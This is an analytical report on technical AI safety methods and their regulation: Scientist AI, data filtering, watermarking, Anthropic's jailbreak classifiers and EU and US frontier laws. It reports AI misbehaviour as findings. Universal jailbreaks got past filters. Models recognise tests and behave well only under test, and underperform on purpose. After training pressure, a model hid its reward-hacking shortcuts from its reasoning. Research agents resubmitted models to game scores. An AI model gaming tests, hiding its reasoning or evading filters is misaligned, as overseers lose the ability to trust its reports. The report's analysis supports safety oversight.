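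Writing the specification may be even harder than modelling the world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Level 3 covers limited properties that people can write by hand, such as keeping a drone inside a certain area. The researchers acknowledge that a formal rule against giving "harmful" advice would require a very detailed world model, since the effects of advice depend on so many facts. Formal guarantees therefore look much more promising for narrow controllers and the software around an AI model than for the general behaviour of a chatbot or agent.

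### An AI that only makes predictions

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, leads a different project at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argues that the usual way of training AI may explain why agents misbehave. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text by people who had their own goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for achieving goals, and staying in operation or gaining control helps with almost any goal. Rewarding answers that people approve of doesn't solve the problem, because people can be flattered or deceived.

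In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions but have no goals. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety.

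The design treats "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as different statements. If a thousand websites claim that a herb cures cancer, a conventional language model learns to produce similar text. The Predictor would instead learn that the websites made the claim and look for the best explanation, which might be that the herb works or that its sellers wrote the websites. Users could then ask how likely it is that the herb cures cancer.

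Training must also ignore the effects of the Predictor's answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call "consequence invariance". If the Predictor were rewarded for forecasts that came true after release, it could learn to make them come true, for example by predicting a bank failure that frightened customers into withdrawing their money. The researchers would therefore train it only on a fixed set of past data. It could still learn that a forecast might cause a bank run, but it would not be rewarded for causing one.

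The formal version of the condition relies on symmetry. For example, a number might move up or down by one at each step, with the Predictor's forecast influencing the direction. A Predictor that satisfies the condition has to treat mirror-image futures alike. It can't push the number towards +10 from every starting point, because it would have to push equally towards −10 in the mirror image. But it could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note this exception and add that the condition is hard to test from the outside.

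When the system has to act, separate code that people can inspect would call on the Predictor. A guardrail would block any answer or action that the Predictor expects to raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Small increases could still add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds by 1%, and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and assume that the whole series stays within a safe limit, which anyone deploying the system would have to demonstrate.

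### The argument that training won't produce a dangerous Predictor

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a Predictor that consistently underestimates the harm its answers would do:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

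The paper's proof takes only a few lines, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The paper argues that C should be small because training never rewards harmful effects and so gives no advantage to Predictors that cause them. It also argues that R should be small because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes.

Their example is a Predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

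Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose 1% of Predictors cannot recognise slow manipulation at all. Those Predictors would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, so R would be about 1%. If C were 2, the theorem would allow a 2% chance of a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the argument can fail if harmful mistakes fall where the training objective barely constrains the Predictor.

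Nobody can currently calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding many would disprove the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also have a simpler result that does not need C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the best possible conclusions from its data, and it is safe if a guardrail based on those conclusions would be safe. This result gives less assurance about a Predictor that a developer stops training early.

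The theorem also doesn't cover people who misuse the system, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper nevertheless claims no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theory gives some reason to hope this is true, but only a comparison with ordinary models of similar cost could show how large the safety tax is.

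### LawZero's progress

The 2026 paper contains no such comparison. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for the tool that separates claims from facts, but they have not completed an algorithm for it. They also leave tests of several central assumptions to future work. As of late 2026, Scientist AI is a detailed design with a conditional safety argument, and the experiments needed to show whether it works at scale have not yet been done.

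LawZero now has the money to attempt them. It had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). The same month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources that LawZero needs to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (Fortin, 2026, *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio*). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article.

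The first product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' models. It would estimate the risk that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if that risk was too high. Like existing monitors, it would be an alarm in Kletz's terms and would leave the agent as hazardous as before. A trustworthy alarm would still be valuable, especially if agents learned to deceive conventionally trained monitors.

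A guardrail would also be easier to evaluate than a complete new kind of AI. LawZero could run it on records of past incidents and count how many harmful and harmless actions it blocks. As with the drunk-driving sensors, false alarms could outnumber correct ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the guardrail classifies 99% of each kind correctly, it would block about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one. A regulator would learn more from good results on such a test than from the theorem alone.

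### Removing dangerous knowledge

Data filtering, which keeps material such as instructions for making a biological weapon out of the training data, is much further along.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Their filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms and then used a classifier to examine them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The models trained on filtered data performed far worse on dangerous biology and as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

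O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the original training data, so a group with more text and computing power might restore more of the knowledge.

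The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. An agent with internet access can look up much of what its developer removed from the training data. Filtering helps most when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find or takes expertise to put together. It helps less with hacking, because the knowledge a model would use to hack also makes it useful for ordinary programming. It also can't remove a tendency to deceive people.

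Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reduced a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% by filtering its pretraining data. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the measured knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) confined dangerous knowledge to particular weights during training and then deleted those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge removed by a standard unlearning method. Their largest model had only 254 million parameters.

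These models are much smaller than frontier systems. Training each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10^22 calculations, by the common rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, over 400 times as many. A larger model might work out missing facts from related ones that the filter left in. Developers could measure this by training two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, but this would be very expensive at frontier scale.

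### Training a model's character

Frontier developers also try to give their models good values. They train a model on examples and explanations of good behaviour rather than listing every forbidden action, and hope that it will apply what it learns in new situations. Anthropic published mixed evidence in 2026 on whether models do this.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved in fictional dilemmas of its own. Its misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from making the decision oneself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

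They also trained a model directly on situations like those in the test. Its score on that test improved, but it did no better in separate audits. A developer that trained its models this way could report excellent results without making them safer in general. This is a good reason for a regulator to keep some tests secret from developers.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful assessment in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over and others do not, but it suggests that their best results are not yet typical.

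Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments, so they could see which training caused the improvement, but only on certain models and tests. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement by researchers who work closely with Claude, and it includes no failure rate that a regulator could use. This broader judgement probably deserves more weight in deciding how much to rely on character training today, but the experiments are more useful for deciding which research to pursue.

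A rate of zero on a test is also limited evidence of safety, because a real agent with access to company systems may face situations unlike any of the test dilemmas. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, models explained away signs that their targets were real.

Character training nevertheless covers hazards that the other approaches miss. It applies to the agent itself, and in principle it works in situations that nobody listed in advance. Developers can also add it to the way they now build frontier models, whereas every other approach except filtering has to wait for a new kind of system. Ammann treats the reliability of such methods as an open question even for ARIA's programme, which uses AI to write proofs and benefits less if that AI is badly aligned.

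### Combining the approaches

A developer could train a model on filtered data, shape its character, run it in a verified sandbox and have a Scientist AI check its actions. If two of these protections each failed once in 1,000 times, and their failures were independent, both would fail at once one time in a million. But independence is less likely when an agent deliberately looks for weaknesses. For example, an agent that convinced itself a target was not real might also describe its actions in a way that misled the Scientist AI. Combining proofs with training would probably help more than combining two kinds of training, because a flaw in the model's values would not create a flaw in the sandbox.

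| Approach | Hazard covered | Largest demonstration | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | An AI system exceeding a stated risk | Narrow controllers, such as those that stop robots from colliding | Accurate world models and specifications for general-purpose AI |
| Verified software around an AI | Flaws that let attackers in or agents out | seL4 and other components in a manned helicopter, which withstood red teams | The cost of large systems, and routes that the specification leaves out |
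| Scientist AI | Hidden goals in the Predictor | A mathematical argument by Bengio and colleagues | A complete trained system, and evidence that C and R are small |
| Data filtering | Dangerous knowledge in the weights | Models with 6.9 billion parameters | Information that an agent can look up, skills with both good and bad uses, and results at frontier scale |
| Character training | Harmful choices by the model itself | Older Claude models, with misbehaviour near zero on one test | Reliable behaviour in situations unlike the training |

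## What must a technical result show before a regulator can require it?

Researchers who announce a new safety method have usually shown that it works on their own models, under conditions they chose. A regulator who requires the method needs it to work at other companies, on later models, and against people trying to evade it. American air pollution law uses the phrase "adequately demonstrated", but nobody has settled what that would mean for AI. The six tests below would catch most of the ways a promising result could become a bad rule.

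| Test | Evidence that would pass it | Risk if a regulator skips it |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces a named harm | A measured fall in that harm, or in something close to it | Companies improve a score and prevent nothing |
| Others can reproduce it | A second team gets a similar result | The result depends on the first team's choices |
| It works at frontier scale and on other developers' models | Trials on several companies' largest models | Some companies cannot comply |
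| It withstands people trying to defeat it | Long attempts by skilled outsiders, with a reward for success | Attackers get round it within weeks |
| Its safety tax is known | Figures for added cost, delay and wrongly refused requests | Users move to less safe products |
| An inspector can check compliance | A check that gives the same answer when someone repeats it | Companies comply only on paper |

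Data filtering reduces a specific harm at little cost, but it has no published results at frontier scale. Putting hidden marks in AI-generated content and blocking requests for help with weapons are further along, because large companies already do both on ordinary users' traffic.

### Marking AI-generated content

Companies in the EU have had to label AI-generated content since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026). The duties apply to businesses that use AI as well as those that make it, according to Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). Article 50 of the AI Act also requires providers to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*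 (凤凰网, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026. The Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Services with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden mark that is extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible, and offer a free tool that detects it.

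Google DeepMind launched SynthID, which adds an invisible pattern to AI-generated images, in August 2023, before either law passed, though it published detailed results only in October 2025. For text, European lawmakers adopted the AI Act in spring 2024, before Google DeepMind published its main results in *Nature* that October. As the European duty took effect, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The law probably spread a method that one company had already shown to be feasible.

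SynthID works at scale. Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames by the time Gowal, Bunel and colleagues published *SynthID-Image* (2025). They also found that a version Google offers to partners beat other published methods on picture quality and on surviving common changes to an image. The safety tax seems small for text too. In the *Nature* study, Google DeepMind tested marking on nearly 20 million chatbot answers and found no sign that users liked the marked ones less. Uuk likewise reports that experts reject claims that marking makes AI writing worse.

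Text is harder to mark than images because a short passage has little room for a pattern. A language model writes by choosing each word from several plausible candidates, and a developer can mark the text by using a secret key to favour some of them. Suppose that favoured words make up 50% of ordinary text by chance and 60% of marked text. A detector that wrongly flags about one human-written passage in 500 would catch about 86% of marked 400-word passages, but only 3% of marked 25-word passages. Thorough rewriting also weakens the pattern.

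A mark can survive common changes to a picture more easily than a deliberate attempt to remove it. A forger can also avoid the mark by running an open-weight model that doesn't add one. Marking therefore helps most with content that people pass on without meaning to deceive anyone. Gowal and colleagues measured whether the mark survives and whether the picture still looks good. They didn't measure how much deception the mark prevents, which depends on whether websites and viewers check for it.

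An inspector could check one company's compliance in an afternoon by requesting a few thousand images and running the detector on them. Checking a picture of unknown origin is harder, because each developer may use a different mark. When Gowal and colleagues wrote their paper, Google's detector was open only to trusted testers. A public detector would be more useful, but forgers could use it to check whether they had removed the mark. 凤凰网 reports that European officials are still writing the common technical standards and the rules for making detectors work together. Poland opened the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement office only on 28 October.

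The EU has thus required marking before the technique passed all six tests. This seems defensible, because marking is cheap and a failed mark leaves people no worse off, unless they start to assume that anything unmarked is real. The Act also requires marks to be effective and robust only as far as feasible.

### Filters for dangerous requests

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that monitor a conversation and stop the model when it starts to give dangerous help, mainly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of what the filters should allow and block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the list to have a language model write many examples of both kinds, then trained the filters on them. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and retrain the filters.

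The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for nearly every question in a field. Someone with no expertise could use one to get help with each step of making a weapon.

Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks on its model Claude, with and without filters meant to block them. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more computation. The filters also raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant.

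Anthropic offered 183 people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype filtered model, and the prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of their attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a less strict version to the public for a week. This version held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on it in total.

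These two results conflict less than they appear to. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 3,000 hours without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that finding one takes more than 1,000 hours on average. One success in 3,700 hours is consistent with that. The public test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week instead of repairing them.

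Anthropic has since greatly reduced the computation the filters need. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate filters for questions and answers with a single one that reads both together, which was harder to get around but needed more computation. They then added an initial filter that needs little computation and passes only suspicious conversations (about a tenth of the total) to the combined one. In the latest version, the initial filter is a probe, a simple formula that reuses calculations the model has already made.

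| Design | Added computing cost | High-risk flaws found by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter for both | About 36% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | About 7% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | About 1% | 1 in 198,000 |

The two middle figures for added compute are estimates, calculated by applying the ratios Cunningham and colleagues report to 23.7%. The 1% comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which also reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests during a month of real traffic, or about 500 per million.

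The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in security. If the newest design were as easy to break as the oldest, and the 14 flaws in those two rows were spread at random across all the attempts, the newest would still have had one flaw or none about 15% of the time. The attackers also faced different questions and rewards in different rounds. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that has no probe, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

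All these figures come from Anthropic's own models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* was on the programme at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but conference reviewers check papers without repeating the experiments. Other developers could probably build something similar. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes evaluations of how well Google's safeguards resist jailbreaks in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. But the probe has to read the model's internals, so each developer would have to train its own.

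An inspector would also have to examine the finished product. During the first round of attacks, a programming error let users receive a little more text after the filter had flagged an answer, and for a time it looked as though someone had found a universal jailbreak. The filter had worked, so certifying it alone would not have caught the fault.

On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably require developers of comparable models to screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. It could limit wrongful refusals and require that independent attackers fail to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours. Prescribing Anthropic's design would be premature, because no other developer has published results with it and Anthropic replaced its first version within a year.

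### What a clean test record supports

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure. A system that fails at rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n trials without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 trials, and a limit of 1 in a million requires about three million, with more needed for each failure.

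| Failures seen | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 7,800 | 7.8 million |

A test like this often fails systems that only just comply. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. A regulator could make compliant systems more likely to pass by running a longer test and allowing a few failures.

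The cost of testing determines which limits are realistic. Three million short questions at ten cents each would cost $300,000, while three million day-long agent tasks at $100 each would cost $300 million. Even a failure rate of 1 in a million may not be reassuring for a popular product, because a service with a billion conversations a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Asking the same question 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. A failure rate can be the wrong measure of resistance to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse and share it. The hours of skilled work needed to find the first such jailbreak are more informative.

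The inference is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of the trials and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are then evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they support an upper limit on its failure rate of about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every trial, even three million clean trials provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Testers usually don't know what share of the trials a model recognises. Developers take this problem seriously. Google, for example, included a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

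Filters are less likely to behave differently when they are being tested, because a classifier performs a narrow task that doesn't depend on whether anyone is observing it. This is an argument for regulating filters sooner than a model's character, even though good character would be more valuable.

### When companies hide the symptom

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A law banning models whose reasoning contains plans to cheat could go wrong, as a small Google training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning shows.

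During the run, terms related to reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a reward, became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). But solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

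An official who counted suspicious words in the model's reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the cheating got worse and became harder to find. The training run was not part of any model that Google released. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them.

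A law could require developers to monitor a model's reasoning and report what they find, but forbid them to train the model on the results. An inspector could check the training code for compliance with that ban. Fining developers for each suspicious passage would encourage them to train the model to omit such passages, because that would be the easiest way to avoid the fines.

### How much evidence should a regulator demand?

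In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill, arguing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The same year, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They called for research on how much AI adds to existing risks, and for plans that match possible policies to different circumstances.

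*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to describe dangers in documents that a court might later see, so the evidence may never exist unless companies have a duty to record it.

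Casper and colleagues also point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the calculation above, nine flights without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 28%, so that record gave engineers little reason to feel reassured.

They propose requiring different amounts of evidence for different rules. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) goes further, arguing that even if today's safety tests were worthless, a duty to analyse and report would still be justified because later rules will need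 the information.

Casper and colleagues note that five of the rival article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not list, and that the article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations only in general terms. Readers should know this, but it doesn't refute the article's argument. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. A reporting duty is a modest commitment, and Bommasani and colleagues supported incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues complain, however, that they gave regulators no particular role in either.

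The disagreement matters most for rules that fall in between. Casper and colleagues list labelling AI content among their 15 process duties, but labelling, unlike filling in a form, needs a technology that works. They define process rules as limits on how developers work, and an order to install a particular filter would fit that definition but cost far more than a report. How serious a mistake would be, and how easily a government could undo it, seem better guides to the evidence a regulator needs than the type of rule.

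The more a safeguard costs, the stronger the evidence a regulator needs before requiring it. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on running its models, and there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. A filter that works would halve that chance, which would be worth $500 million a year. If the filter adds 1% to the running costs, it costs $100 million a year, and requiring it makes sense if the chance that it works is above 20%. If it adds 23.7%, it costs $2.37 billion a year, and requiring it would be a mistake even if it certainly worked. Anthropic therefore lowered the standard of proof that a regulator should demand when it made its filters cheaper.

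In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock take a middle position, avoiding heavy rules for now but building up the government's ability to write and enforce them. That would require expert staff, powers to collect information, whistleblower protections and definitions that officials can update quickly. Such institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence may be unable to act on it. This argument is persuasive, but a well-staffed regulator would still need someone to show that a method works.

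### Who should pay for demonstrations?

AI developers could reasonably pay to test their own products, as drug companies do. Attack tests would not seriously burden a company that spends billions on computing power. At $150 an hour, the 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's latest filters would have cost about $255,000, and the prizes in the public test came to $55,000.

Individual companies have little reason to show that a method works for the whole industry. Anthropic, for example, would gain little from paying for trials on Google's models, and Google would risk creating a new duty for itself by running them. Since everyone would benefit from knowing whether the method works, it makes more sense to fund the trials with public money or a levy on all developers. Winter and Bullock would have taxpayers bear the costs of preparing to regulate, and expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

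Some demonstrations would strain a public budget. Testing data filtering properly at frontier scale, for example, requires a second model for comparison, which the developer may not want. A government could pay for that model, or pay a developer that is already about to retrain to include the comparison. Whoever pays, an independent party should publish the results, including the failures, because a company that could withhold bad results might run ten trials and publish only the best one.

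### Automated safety research

AI agents have made some of this work much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with the others. The agents had up to 48 hours and could see their scores on several tests, but not the questions. The researchers kept one further test secret.

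The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on the secret test, and still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also asked 28 people with AI safety experience for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

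An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours each would cost about $960, plus the cost of chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. At that price, a regulator could have agents adapt a published method to each developer's model, which would help with the tests of reproduction and scale. Developers would also find it harder to argue that reducing a well-known, measurable fault is too expensive.

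The method has begun to work on larger models. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that the agent nearly matched all of Anthropic's safety work.

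Cheap research also makes tests easier to game. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Companies could do the same with a legal test. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The regulator would have to count every attempt. It would also need several tests, because when the agents tried to improve results on only one, the improvement did not carry over to others.

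So far the agents mostly do incremental research. When they worked on flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one published idea. Requiring more original methods improved audit results for one fault and worsened them for another. The agents also need a score to optimize, and nobody has one for many of the most serious risks. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. They warn that safety may then improve more slowly than capability.

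## How do duties to follow the state of the art take in new methods?

A regulator convinced that a new safety method works could write it into a rule, but would then need another rule for the next method. Legislators sometimes avoid this by requiring companies to follow the state of the art, meaning the best methods developed so far, without naming any. The duty becomes stricter as methods improve. The European Union and three American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and the European law relies heavily on this kind of duty.

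### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. The safety chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*.

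Under the safety chapter, a company must define measurable levels of risk and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. In practice, this is closer to a process requirement than a performance standard, because each company chooses its own levels and only has to justify them.

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices".

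New York's RAISE Act requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The stricter bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final version uses California's language for the framework, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

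Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main duty | How a new method becomes part of the duty | Largest fine |
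|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Assess and reduce systemic risks | When it becomes the state of the art | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | When the company adds it to its framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
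| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same, with a yearly audit | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws requires exploratory research or a particular way of building AI. The European Code comes closest to a research duty, since its signatories must include open-ended testing in their evaluations to look for unexpected behaviour. Its provisions on protecting a model's weights also come close to a design standard. They list specific measures, such as 256-bit encryption and sandboxes, but a company may replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective.

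The state laws do make a company's own promises enforceable. If OpenAI had put its 20% commitment to superalignment in a framework of this kind, California could probably have fined it for falling short. But a $1 million fine is small next to the $50 million that the company in the earlier example expected to lose on its exploratory project. A cautious lawyer would also advise a company to leave such promises out, so that it can't be fined for breaking them. The Illinois auditors will face the same limit, since they check whether a company has followed its framework and the other requirements, not whether the framework is ambitious.

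The state laws may not survive in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### What "state of the art" means in the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. A method can therefore be the state of the art before most providers use it. Once they all use it, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art then consists of methods developed since.

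The definition applies wherever a signatory's commitments use the term. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate models, work out how harm could occur, estimate how likely and severe it would be, and test whether their safeguards work. The safeguards themselves only have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. A company therefore doesn't always have to install state-of-the-art filters.

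The Code's introductory recitals narrow this gap somewhat. Under recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under recital (f), the chapter should encourage companies to "advance the state of the art in AI safety and security", and a new method deserves consideration for wider use if a company can show that it is at least as safe and more efficient. Recitals guide how officials read the commitments but impose no duties of their own, so a company that did no research to advance the state of the art would not break the Code.

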